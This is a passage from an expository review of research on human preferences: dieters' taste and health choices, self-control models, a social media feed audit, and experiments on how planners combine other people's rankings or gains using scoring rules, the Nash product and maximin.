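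Even in addiction, wanting does not determine every choice. Robinson and Berridge note that people with addictions can sometimes resist temptation, and that weaker self-control makes urges harder to restrain. A model based on wanting alone would not account for that restraint. It is also unclear how often wanting and liking separate outside addiction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes the separation as a departure from the norm, often involving drugs or disease that disturb the dopamine system.

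### Dieters in a brain scanner

Experiments on food choice come closer to the dieter's problem, although they usually measure how tasty and how healthy people think a food is, which are only rough stand-ins for liking and approval. The best-known study, *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009), scanned the brains of 37 dieters. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. They then chose between each food and a reference food they had rated as neutral on both, knowing they would get the result of one randomly selected choice.

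The researchers used the dieters' choices to class 19 as self-controllers, who took health and taste into account, and 18 as non-self-controllers, who went by taste alone. This difference in behavior is therefore partly a result of the sorting, but the scans provided separate evidence. In both groups, the more a dieter wanted to eat the food, the greater the activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region where Soutschek and colleagues found a common scale for other people's preferences. Activity there reflected both health and taste in self-controllers, but only taste in the others.

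Hare and colleagues argued for a single value signal, which the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex adjusts to include health. Some neuroscientists had proposed instead that an impatient valuation system and a patient one compete for control of behavior. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when dieters resisted temptation, but if it held a rival value signal, its activity should also have tracked the health ratings, and it did not.

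In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met the original criteria for self-control, so the researchers relaxed them and compared 15 self-controllers with the other 65 people.

They again found the value signal, and it again reflected health in self-controllers but not in the others. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.093), and Hare and colleagues had not tested that difference.

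The researchers did not confirm the role of the dorsolateral region. On average, it was no more active when people resisted temptation than when they gave in. The researchers could reproduce the original result only by picking out each person's most responsive point within the region. This method is a poor basis for the original claim, because it also found an effect in white matter, the brain's wiring, where there should be none.

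Other studies do suggest that the region has some role. Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*, linked its activity to self-control in 41 female students. Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions*, changed the region's activity instead of just recording it, by passing a weak current through the scalp to inhibit it in 57 people. These people chose the healthier food about 6 percentage points less often than before when it was the less tasty one, and taste had more weight in the fitted model. A modeler can be fairly confident that people combine taste and health into one value, but less confident about how the brain sets the weights.

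### When taste and health enter the decision

Someone may choose cake because they care little about health, or because they decide before health has had time to influence them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that cake is 4 points ahead of fruit on taste and 5 points behind on health, and that the dieter gives each a weight of 0.5. In the model that Maier and colleagues used, evidence for the cake builds up at a rate of

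$$\begin{cases} 0.5 \times 4 = 2 & \text{before health enters} \\ 0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 5 = -0.5 & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

If health starts to affect the evidence after 0.4 seconds and there is no noise, the evidence for the cake reaches 0.8 by then and falls afterwards. Of two dieters who give health the same weight, one who needs only 0.7 points of evidence to decide will already have chosen the cake, while one who needs a full point will choose the fruit after 4 seconds.

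Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness*, recorded the path of a computer cursor as 28 students moved it to the food they wanted from each pair. Taste began to affect the cursor's path about 195 milliseconds before health did. Differences in this timing explained between 13% and 39% of the variation in self-control between students. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* reports a similar delay of 144 milliseconds.

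The method may partly explain these delays. Sullivan and colleagues treated an attribute as entering the decision when its effect on the cursor became statistically significant and stayed so. A weaker effect takes longer to reach significance, so health could appear to enter late only because the students cared less about it.

Maier and colleagues used choices and response times from 272 people, including those in the mouse-tracking study, to estimate how much weight each person gave taste and health, and separately, when each attribute began to affect the choice. Health entered later than taste for 130 people (48%), and the average delay was about a thousandth of a second. This is strong evidence against a general rule that taste comes first, but individuals differed. When 37 people returned two weeks later, 76% considered the same attribute first as before, and 92% still gave more weight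 to the same attribute.

In another of the experiments, instructions to consider health led people to consider it earlier and give it more weight. The electric current changed the weight on taste but not the timing, so the two can vary separately. Including timing slightly improved predictions of new choices, reducing the mean squared error from 0.170 to 0.163. A modeler predicting only ordinary food choices could leave timing out, but would need it to predict what happens when people have to hurry.

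### Choosing for tonight or for later

Delay can also change what people choose when they have plenty of time to decide. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) studied choices between "vices", which bring a small reward now and a large downside later, and "virtues", which do the reverse. In one experiment, people picked films to watch on different days. About 66% chose a lowbrow film for the same night, 37% for the next occasion and 29% for the one after that.

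Nandi took this research to suggest that people give priority to liking in the short term and to approval in the long term, but the pull of an immediate reward could equally reflect wanting. People who choose several films at once may also just want variety, which would explain why they mix the two kinds of film but not why the lowbrow ones tend to come first.

### A planner and an impulsive self

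Economists have explained such reversals by dividing a person in two. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a farsighted planner who has to manage a series of "doers", each of whom cares only about the present. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about indulging, or can remove the temptation in advance. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published a related model in 2006, in which a long-run self pays a cost to restrain a short-run self. In its simplest form, the person chooses the option $x$ with the largest value of

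$$V(x) - \gamma\,\bigl[\max_y U(y) - U(x)\bigr],$$

where $V$ is long-run value, $U$ is immediate pleasure, and $\gamma$ is the cost of giving up a point of pleasure. The term $\max_y U(y)$ is the pleasure of the most tempting option available.

That term is the same for every option on a menu, so the person picks the same option as someone who maximizes the weighted sum $V + \gamma U$. To tell the two models apart, we have to let people choose their menus. Say that fruit has a long-run value of 10 and a pleasure of 2, cake has a long-run value of 4 and a pleasure of 8, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The dieter picks the fruit, but resisting the cake takes 3 points off the value of the meal. They would therefore give up as much as 3 points to eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake. Someone who maximizes the weighted sum would give up nothing, because they would pick the fruit and value it the same in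 either place.

The models also predict different choices from a menu if each extra point of restraint is harder than the last. In this invented example, the difficulty of restraint is 0.1 times the square of the pleasure given up.

| | Long-run value | Pleasure | Value after cost, no sundae | Value after cost, with sundae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 10 | 2 | **6.4** | 0 |
| Cake | 4 | 8 | 4 | **2.4** |
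| Sundae | −10 | 12 | | −10 |

A dieter who would choose fruit over cake switches to cake when a sundae is also on offer, as a compromise between restraint and indulgence. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot produce this switch.

Some evidence suggests that restraint takes effort. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin reported in 1999 that 63% of people who were memorizing seven digits chose cake over fruit salad, compared with 41% of those memorizing two. Memorizing more digits may have made restraint harder, but it could also have led people to give health less weight or to consider it later. A 2016 replication by 23 laboratories tested the related idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, and found an effect close to zero.

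We can compare the three types of model by their predictions for two experiments.

| | Hurrying the dieter | Offering to remove a temptation the dieter would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | No systematic shift towards taste | The dieter is indifferent |
| Planner and impulsive self | More indulgence if hurry makes restraint harder | The dieter may pay for it |
| Weights that change during the decision | A shift towards whichever attribute enters first | The dieter is indifferent in the simplest version |

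Maier and colleagues argued that their data also rule out models in which a fast automatic process competes with a slow deliberate one. Choices that people made before the second attribute entered the decision were at least as sensitive to the first attribute as later choices were, so they were not guesses or habits. This finding is compatible with the economists' models, in which the impulsive self can respond precisely to how good a food tastes.

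### What people click on and what they want to see

Outside the laboratory, people do pay to restrict themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let smartphone users set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. In their model, self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. People who chose by a fixed weighted sum would have had no reason to limit themselves, so these results favor a model with a planner.

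Social media companies face a practical version of Nandi's problem, because they must decide which evidence of their users' preferences to follow. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in 2023 and published the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). The feed ranked tweets largely by how likely users were to engage with them, for example by replying or sharing. For each user, the researchers collected the tweets at the top of this feed and the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

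Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so behavior was a reasonable guide to what they said they wanted. But they did not prefer the political tweets it selected, which were more often angry and hostile to the other side. When the researchers ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead, there was less anger and hostility, but this may also have shown users fewer tweets from the other side.

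The audit shows that a model fitted to engagement can mispredict what people say they want, and that the error depends on the kind of content. It doesn't show whether desire conflicts with enjoyment or with approval. A user may reject an angry tweet because it was unpleasant to read, or may enjoy it and still think it was a bad use of their time. Separate questions about enjoyment and approval could distinguish these cases.

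## Deciding for others when only their rankings are known

A planner who chooses for other people can ask each of them for a ranking. These rankings are easier to observe than one person's enjoyment, desire and approval, and an experimenter can present conflicts between them that distinguish one rule for combining preferences from another. Ambuehl and Bernheim used such conflicts to find out which rules planners follow when they know how everyone ranks the options but not how strongly anyone feels. They reported detailed results in 2021, and the American Economic Review published the revised study in May 2026.

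### Choosing between symbols

The planners were 405 students at two universities in Zurich. They chose task assignments for groups of five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker would get $15 for doing one of five tasks, such as labeling images or looking for hate speech in tweets. Planners usually had three options, each a way of dividing the five tasks among the workers.

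The workers had already ranked the tasks, and they had a reason to be honest. There was a 5% chance that a computer would pick two tasks at random and give the worker the one they had ranked higher. The workers did not know how their task would be chosen otherwise, so they could see no advantage in lying.

Planners saw each option as a geometric symbol, along with every worker's ranking of the symbols. They did not know which worker would do which task. A planner who thought nobody should have to read hate speech, for example, could not act on that opinion. For one planner in four, one of the 28 profiles they saw contained the rankings of a real group of workers. The planner did not know which one, so any choice might affect those workers.

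The layout of a profile could itself favor a rule. A planner who sees all the last places together may try to avoid them, while one who sees two options side by side may count how many workers prefer each. The researchers therefore used three layouts and gave each planner one of them at random:

- a column for each worker, with the symbols in order of preference;
- a column for each symbol, showing which workers ranked it first, second and third;
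- a grid with the rank that each worker gave each symbol.

Planners could also hide a symbol to compare the others. The layouts produced similar results. The main difference was that the Borda rule was more common than near-antiplurality (a scoring rule with $s$ above 0.8) in two layouts but less common when each symbol had its own column.

Five workers can rank three options in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways. If we count only how many workers hold each ranking, there are 252 profiles, and if we also ignore the options' names, there are 42. Many of these don't help distinguish between rules, such as the one in which all five workers agree. The researchers kept 17 on which well-known rules disagree.

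### What the planners chose

Each rule predicts a pattern of choices across the 17 profiles. Four of the profiles show how these patterns differ.

| Workers' rankings | Plurality | Condorcet | Borda | Near-antiplurality | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 workers: A > B > C; 3 workers: C > A > B | C | C | A | A | A (86%) |
| 1 worker: A > B > C; 2 workers: C > A > B; 2 workers: B > A > C | B or C | A | A | A | A (96%) |
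| 2 workers: A > B > C; 3 workers: C > B > A | C | C | C | B | B (61%) |
| 1 worker: A > B > C; 4 workers: C > B > A | C | C | C | B | C (70%) |

In the profile where 61% of planners chose B, three of the five workers rank C first, the other two rank C last, and all five rank B second. Plurality, Condorcet and Borda all pick C. As with the host's five guests, a scoring rule picks B only if $s$ is above 0.6. When four workers rank C first, $s$ has to be above 0.8 for B to win, and only 29% of planners chose B.

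Ten of the 17 profiles let us estimate roughly how $s$ varies among planners, because in each the Condorcet winner wins when $s$ is low and a compromise option wins when $s$ is high.

| The compromise wins if $s$ is above | Planners who chose it |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 86% |
| 1/2 | 63–75% |
| 3/5 | 61% |
| 2/3 | 39–43% |
| 3/4 | 25–29% |
| 4/5 | 29% |

If all the planners used scoring rules and made no mistakes, the middle planner would have an $s$ between 3/5 and 2/3. This planner would care 1.5 to 2 times as much (the ratio of $s$ to $1-s$) about sparing a worker their last choice as about giving a worker their first.

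The researchers also matched each planner to the rule most likely to have produced all 17 choices, assuming the planner sometimes chose at random. They considered 22 rules, along with a reversed version of each for planners who wanted to harm the workers. They repeated the matching using planners' answers about which other options they thought were just as good.

- About 62% of planners fitted a scoring rule with $s$ above one half.
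- Borda and near-antiplurality were the most common rules, and together accounted for 30% to 40% of planners.
- Between 5% and 7% fitted a runoff rule.
- Fewer than 5% fitted the Condorcet rule.
- At most 1% fitted plurality.

Hardly anyone fitted a reversed rule. Of the planners, 42% matched their assigned rule in every profile, and the rest behaved as if they had chosen at random in an average of 2.7 of the 17 profiles. The 42% is partly due to some rules being easier to match than others. Borda, for example, allows ties in several profiles, so it is easier to match perfectly than near-antiplurality. But the fit was still much better than chance. The average planner's estimated error rate was 10%, compared with 46% for simulated planners who always chose at random.

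Ambuehl and Bernheim describe Kara and Sertel (2005) as the most closely related earlier study. It used hypothetical choices between abstract options in four profiles to compare Condorcet, Borda and a rule called majoritarian compromise. Majoritarian compromise picks an option that a majority ranks first, if there is one, and otherwise counts first and second places together. All three rules pick C in the profile where three of five workers rank C first and everyone ranks B second, but most of the Zurich planners chose B there. A study limited to those rules could not explain that choice and would have to assign these planners to the closest-fitting rule, even though it fit poorly.

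### Looking for majority rule and for missing rules

The estimated share for Condorcet rose from under 5% to 10.6% when the researchers allowed every possible fallback for profiles without a Condorcet winner. Some of this increase would occur by chance, because a more flexible rule fits more patterns.

They got a cleaner comparison by adding a fourth option. In one profile, the five workers ranked A and B as follows.

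| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank of B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Three of the five workers prefer A to B, and A also beats the other two options, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has better ranks overall. Each has two first places and one last place, but B's other two ranks are both second, while A's are second and third. No scoring rule that gives each rank a different score can pick A. About 21% of planners chose A, and 69% chose B. Only 11.6% chose the Condorcet winner both here and in a similar profile, and some of them may have been using plurality, under which A and B tie. Ambuehl and Bernheim estimated that 6% to 7% of planners followed some version of the Condorcet rule.

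A shortlist can also fit well but omit a rule that many people use. To check, the researchers looked for groups of planners whose choices were closer to one another's than to any rule on the list. The largest group had 19 of the 405 planners. Their rule differed from near-antiplurality in only one profile, where near-antiplurality picks an option that four workers rank second and one ranks last. These planners instead chose the option that three workers ranked first and two ranked last. Perhaps they were reluctant to pick something that was nobody's favorite and somebody's least favorite.

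When the researchers allowed for ten such groups, the ten together contained 12% of planners, and none of the other nine had more than 2%. These results make it unlikely that the shortlist missed a common way of handling the 17 profiles, though the search could only find rules that differ on those profiles.

### From tasks to politics, and from Zurich to elsewhere

Five Swiss citizens ranked the five largest Swiss political parties, and the same students chose on their behalf which party should receive a donation of 30 francs. The students again saw only symbols. The share of students whose choices fitted a rule with $s$ above one half was about 14 percentage points lower than for the choices about work, and Borda and the more majoritarian rules were more common.

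Even so, planners' choices about work helped predict their choices about donations. A prediction scored 1 if the rule picked only the option the planner chose, and a half or a third if the rule allowed a two-way or three-way tie that included that option. The average score was 0.76, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Much of that improvement came from having a sensible shortlist of rules, since randomly assigning the same mix of rules to planners would have scored about 0.65. The remaining gain shows that planners carried some of their own approach from one kind of decision to the other.

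The researchers then had 805 Americans and 712 Swedes choose, in the same way, which of four charities should receive a donation. The distributions of rules did not differ significantly between the two countries, and both resembled that of the Swiss students. Only 8.0% of the Americans and 5.8% of the Swedes chose the Condorcet winner in both of the four-option profiles designed to detect it. The American and Swedish participants saw only seven of the three-option profiles, so their individual classifications are less reliable. The comparison also covers only wealthy democracies.

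Ambuehl and Bernheim asked the same people about two imaginary politicians, one whom most citizens either love or hate, and one who is nobody's favorite but whom most would accept. About 80% said the second better represented the will of the citizens. People with a higher $s$ were slightly more likely to say so, but the difference could be due to chance. How someone chooses between symbols may therefore be a poor predictor of which politicians they would support.

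### Reading strength of preference into ranks

Planners might avoid options that someone ranks last because they think a last choice is much worse than a middle one, or because they care about ranks in themselves. The test in which the researchers removed an option that planners had not chosen gives some initial evidence about which reason applies. In one profile, three workers prefer B to A, but another worker ranks B last, and nobody ranks A last.

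| | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three options available | 63% | 37% | 0.5% |
| C unavailable but still in the rankings | 57% | 43% | |
| C removed from the rankings too | 1% | 99% | |

Almost nobody wanted C. Making it unavailable but leaving it in the rankings made no significant difference, while removing it from the rankings changed nearly everyone's choice to B. In another profile, making an unpopular option unavailable lowered the share choosing the compromise from 75% to 64%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Removing that option from the rankings lowered the share to 1%.

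So planners who almost never follow majority rule with three options almost always follow it with two. They also used it when two options tied on ranks. After the researchers removed the least popular option from the four-option profile, A and B had the same number of first, second and third places. A still beat B head-to-head, and the share choosing A rose from 21% to 62%.

Planners may have used C to judge how strongly workers feel about A and B, as Maskin argued one should. But a planner who only counted last places, without considering strength of feeling, would make the same choices. Once C is removed from the rankings, that planner can no longer see that one worker ranks B below C and nobody ranks A below C.

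For stronger evidence, the researchers asked planners how much money workers would need to do the tasks they ranked first, second and third. If a planner's answers are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and the planner wants to keep the total burden as low as possible, the score of a middle rank should be

$$s = \frac{r_3 - r_2}{r_3 - r_1}.$$

Suppose a planner thinks a worker would need $3 to do their favorite task, $4 for the next and $8 for the last. Moving a worker from their last choice to their second then saves $4, and moving them from their last choice to their first saves $5, so $s$ should be 4/5, or 0.8.

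Planners whose beliefs implied a higher $s$ tended to make choices that fitted a higher $s$, but the link was weak. On average, a difference of 0.1 in the $s$ implied by their beliefs went with a difference of only about 0.017 in the $s$ that best fitted their choices. For choices about work alone, the link was not statistically significant. Rough guesses about money would make any real link look weaker than it is.

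Evidence also suggests that beliefs are only part of the explanation. The $s$ implied by a planner's beliefs about work was unrelated to the $s$ implied by their beliefs about political donations, but planners who favored compromise in one setting tended to favor it in the other. Something besides their guesses about how strongly people felt must have stayed the same across the two settings, and Ambuehl and Bernheim interpreted it as a concern for the ranks themselves.

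In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) studied what a planner who makes such inferences should do. They found that three ideals of justice lead to three familiar scoring rules: plurality, Borda and antiplurality. Borda suits a planner who wants the largest total welfare and accepts Borda's argument for equal spacing, while antiplurality suits one who cares most about the worst-off person. An $s$ above one half could therefore come from a belief that last places are especially bad or from a concern for the worst-off, and choices between rankings alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

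### German legislators

Evidence from politicians suggests that beliefs about strength of feeling do not fully explain the preference for compromise. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) invited all 2,588 members of Germany's state and federal parliaments to a similar experiment, and 423 took part. For each of six profiles, the legislators chose which of three political foundations should receive €30 on behalf of five citizens. The foundations appeared as letters, so legislators could not favor their own side. Each legislator knew there was a 10% chance that one of the profiles was real.

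The legislators, like the students, put more weight on avoiding last choices than on granting first choices. This tendency was strongest in parties near the political center and weakest in those furthest to the left and right. The researchers then asked how much citizens would pay to bring about or prevent a donation to their first, second and last choices. If the legislators had maximized the total of these amounts, they would have sided with majorities much more often than they did. A model in which each extra euro of benefit to the same citizen counted for less fit their choices better.

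Suppose a legislator thinks each citizen would pay €10 for their first choice, €4 for their second and nothing for their last. In the profile where three of five people rank C first and all five rank B second, C is worth €30 in total and B €20. But if we add up the square roots of the amounts instead, B wins by 10 to about 9.5.

Ambuehl and colleagues saw this as consistent with a wish to reduce inequality. It could also mean that legislators thought amounts of money understate how much people mind getting the option they ranked last.

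Only 16% of the legislators responded. The researchers weighted the answers by age, education and party, but this would not correct the results if legislators more interested in compromise were more likely to take part. Well over a thousand members of the German public did the same task, and their choices did not differ significantly from the legislators'. Members of the public underestimated how much both groups favored compromise, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

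### How far the findings extend

Real planners usually know what the options are. A host who thinks stew is unhealthy may discount a guest's wish for it. The experiments prevented this by representing the options as symbols, so they measure how people weigh preferences they have no reason to disagree with. Anyone modeling the host would need to include the host's own opinions, or at least check that they make no difference.

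The groups were also small. A scoring rule selects the same option for 5,000 people as for five if the proportions are the same, but a planner may react differently to two identifiable workers who get their last choice than to 2,000 strangers who do. With only three options, we also can't tell whether planners dislike only last place or low ranks in general. This would matter a great deal with ten dishes, where planners might treat a guest's ninth choice as nearly acceptable or as nearly the worst.

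The stakes in these experiments were low. The workers got $15 whichever task they did, and each choice by a student planner had less than a 1% chance of affecting real workers. The planners still seem to have chosen carefully, since 98% or 99% of them picked the best option in profiles where one option had the best ranks and also won every majority vote. But a planner who infers strength of preference from ranks should use a different $s$ when last place means losing a home than when it means an hour of dull work. An $s$ estimated from these experiments is best treated as a starting point for cases with higher stakes.

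The researchers changed the workers' colors and positions in every round so that a planner could not favor one worker to make up for an earlier disappointment. A host who cooks for the same guests every week may well take turns pleasing them, and would then serve a dish that no fixed rule for a single evening predicts.

Finally, the planners could assume the rankings were honest. The University of Zurich's *Choosing for others* contrasts their preference for compromise with most elections, where voters can support the candidates they like but can do little to oppose those they dislike. But voters could manipulate a system based on the planners' rules. In the profile where three workers rank C first, two rank A first and all five rank B second, a planner with an $s$ of 0.7 gives B 3.5 points and C 3, so B wins. If one of C's supporters falsely ranks A second and B last, B falls to 2.8 points,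 A rises to 2.7, and C wins with 3.

Ambuehl and Bernheim point out in the revised version of their paper that, as a general difficulty, the principles that make manipulation hard lead to outcomes people find unappealing. A planner who suspects the guests of exaggerating might therefore put less weight on last-place rankings, even if the planner wants just as much to spare everyone a bad meal.

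## Deciding for others when the size of each gain is known

Planners who know how much each option benefits each group don't have to guess this from rankings, but they must still judge how much a dollar matters to each group.

### The product against the sum

Moore and colleagues used their health proposals to find out what people choose when one proposal has the highest utilitarian sum and another has the highest Nash product. Each case had three proposals for three groups. The proposals could cut the cost of a visit, shorten the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, or add years to people's lives. In the "focused" cases, every gain was 1, 51 or 101.

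Nine numbers are hard to compare, so some participants also saw charts. One chart showed the gains as bars, so the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. The other showed each proposal as a box with the three gains as its sides, so the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume. The researchers collected 216 answers for each type of display, using 18 focused cases in which the two rules disagreed.

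| Display | Product's choice | Sum's choice | The other proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 116 | 37 | 63 |
| Area chart | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume chart | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 |

People choosing at random would have picked each proposal about 72 times. The product did best with the area chart, which should have favored the sum, rather than with the volume chart, which might have pushed people towards the product. The product was also well ahead without any chart. The charts seem mainly to have stopped people from choosing the proposal that neither rule recommends.

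Many people who saw only text were probably confused. When the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, people who saw only text chose it 42% of the time, compared with 64% to 76% for people who saw charts. The participants, all Americans, were also unusually careful. They had all answered every question correctly on a chart-reading test, which only 20% of 3,239 applicants did.

### Which values of α fit

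Only 162 of the 19,657 possible focused cases separated the two rules, because the gains could take only three values. With those values, the sum and the product have different clear winners only when one proposal gives the groups 1, 101 and 101 and another gives each of them 51. The focused cases therefore repeated essentially one comparison, in which any planner with an inequality aversion above about 0.47 prefers the equal split.

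Maximin also picks 51 for each group, so these answers are not evidence for the product over maximin. No focused case can be, unless the proposals tie under maximin, because the proposal with the larger minimum also has the larger product. A planner who maximizes the total but insists on at least $10 for every group would also choose the equal proposal.

In another set of cases, the researchers drew the gains at random from 1 to 101, and the sum and the product gave different answers in about 17% of them. People again favored the product. Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the product over maximin, which suggests that most people's $\alpha$ is not extremely large. Suppose a planner has to choose between a proposal with savings of $20, $80 and $80 and one with savings of $25, $30 and $30. A planner using maximin would pick the second, but one with an $\alpha$ below about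 4.2 would pick the first.

Together, the comparisons suggest that $\alpha$ is usually above about one half but not extremely large. The Nash product, at $\alpha = 1$, fits this range, but so do 0.7 and 3. To show that the product predicts choices better than those values, researchers would need cases where the predictions differ, such as the choices between unequal savings of $20, $80 and $80 and various equal savings.

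The same problem affects the comparison with a rule that penalizes inequality. Moore and colleagues tried eleven weights for the penalty, and whenever the two rules picked different options, people preferred the one the product rule picked. But at two moderate weights, the rules always picked the same option in the focused cases, so a penalty of that size explains the answers equally well.

The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. In the focused cases where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the proposal favored by the product in 83% to 93% of its answers and never chose the one favored by the sum. But when the rules agreed, it chose the proposal they both favored no more often than chance in three of the four conditions. Choosing the product's proposal when the rules disagree is therefore not enough to show that a person or a model uses the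 product rule.

The choice between these rules may matter less in everyday cases. When the researchers applied both to three existing data sets of moral judgments, the two rules gave different results in only 0.7% to 1.5% of cases.

### Protecting whoever does worst

Other experiments have found more support for maximin. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests. Participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and the researchers asked what a fair decision-maker should do. The paper gives an example with these values:

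| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest who enjoys it less | 3 | **5** | 4 | 2 |
| Guest who enjoys it more | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | **15** | 14 |
| Product | 12 | 40 | **44** | 24 |

Drink 2 is the maximin choice, and drink 3 has the largest sum. Someone who only wants the guests to be equally happy picks drink 1, even though both guests would prefer drink 2. Someone who wants to make one guest as happy as possible picks drink 4.

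Maximin described people's choices best, though the sum and the wish for equality also fit them to a lesser extent. The researchers did not test the Nash product, which picks the same drink as the sum in this example. A planner prefers drink 2 to drink 3 if $\alpha$ is above about 1.5. Some of the people who appeared to follow maximin may therefore have had a moderate $\alpha$ and been willing to accept a small loss for the less happy guest in return for a large enough gain for the other.

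People may instead want the largest total, provided everyone gets a minimum amount. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income before any of them knew which income they would receive. The groups usually chose to maximize the average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences* (Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen, 2023) cites this work and a later experiment as evidence that such mixtures are popular and that pure maximin has little support.

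Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $15 and a planner has three proposals.

| Savings for the three groups | Total | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 100, 100 | **210** | 100,000 | 10 |
| 20, 80, 80 | 180 | **128,000** | 20 |
| 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 91,125 | **45** |

The first proposal has the largest total but leaves one group below the minimum. The planner therefore picks the second, which also has the highest Nash product. If the third proposal saved each group $55, it would have the highest product, but a planner with a $15 minimum would still pick the second, because its savings of $20, $80 and $80 have a larger total. Cases like this can show whether people have a minimum in mind or become gradually more concerned as someone's share gets smaller.

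The students in these groups also had a personal reason to want a guarantee, because any of them might have ended up with the lowest income. Someone who disliked risk and cared only about their own income could have voted for the same principle. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about planners, whose own income is not at stake.

Masthoff found something similar when people chose what a group of viewers should watch. Under the "average without misery" rule, the planner removes anything that some viewer rates below a minimum, then picks the option with the highest average rating. Masthoff also asked people to judge how satisfied each viewer would be with programs selected by different rules. Multiplying the ratings did best, since it was the only rule that everyone thought would satisfy every viewer. One very low rating sharply reduces a product, so multiplication protects viewers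 from misery without a fixed minimum.

In several experiments that Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reported in 2004, people divided money among three participants, including themselves, but received the same amount whichever division they chose. Concern for both the total and the smallest share explained their choices better than a dislike of gaps between people did. Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that many of the participants were students of economics or business, and that economics students cared more about the total than other people did. A model fitted to such a group may therefore give the total too much weight for the general public.

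### Dividing harm

Planners sometimes have to decide who bears a burden. In the brain-imaging study by Zoh and colleagues, 68 people chose whether one person would keep a hand in painfully cold water for a long time or three or four people would each do so for less time. Sharing the task meant more pain in total. Participants first tried the water for 20 seconds. The researchers told them, falsely, that one of their choices would affect real people, and most believed it.

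Participants protected the single person in 59% of their choices. A strict follower of maximin would have done so in every case where the single person would suffer longer than each member of the group. The researchers explained the difference with a model that separates two concerns. Let $g$ be how many more seconds the single person would suffer than each member of the group, and let $T$ be how many more seconds the group would suffer in total than the single person. We can rearrange the model so that the planner protects the single person, apart from random error, if

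$$w\,(g - t) > (1-w)\,T.$$

Here $w$ is the weight on preventing the worst individual harm, and $t$ is the extra harm the planner considers acceptable for one person to bear. For the participants as a group, the estimates were $w = 0.95$ and $t \approx 10$ seconds.

| One person suffers | Each of three people suffers | Left side | Right side | Planner protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 | The single person |
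| 70 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.95 × 0 = 0 | 0.05 × 110 = 5.5 | The group |

Most people gave nearly all the weight to the worst individual harm but differed widely in $t$, and $w$ and $t$ were not significantly correlated. A modeler who estimated only $w$ would therefore miss much of the variation between people. Zoh and colleagues interpret $t$ as a judgement about how much extra harm the single person could reasonably accept. But $t$ also works as a fixed bonus for the option that hurts one person instead of several, so someone who wanted fewer people to suffer would show the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare two ways of dividing pain among the same number of people.

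The researchers suggest several reasons people might be especially reluctant to concentrate harm on one person. People may think pain is worse when nobody else shares it. They may also worry that the single person will be unusually vulnerable, a concern some participants mentioned afterwards.

### Why the studies point to different rules

Some of the disagreement could come from the options available. The table shows what a planner with an $\alpha$ of 2 would choose in three of the cases above.

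| Options | Planner's choice | Rules that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 101, 101 or 51, 51, 51 | 51, 51, 51 | Nash product and maximin |
| 4, 11 or 5, 8 | 5, 8 | Maximin |
| 20, 80, 80 or 25, 30, 30 | 20, 80, 80 | Utilitarian sum and Nash product |

An experimenter who compared only the sum, the product and maximin could conclude from the middle case that this planner follows maximin, and from the last case that the planner does not, even though the planner used the same rule throughout. Experiments that appear to disagree about the best rule may therefore be compatible with one value of $\alpha$, but we can only find out by estimating $\alpha$ from the individual choices.

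The wording of the question could also change people's answers. Moore and colleagues asked for the best compromise, which may have led people to look for a proposal that every group could accept. Gates and colleagues note that questions about fairness tend to bring out concern for equality and for people in need. When asked which society they would like to live in, people weigh equality against the total.

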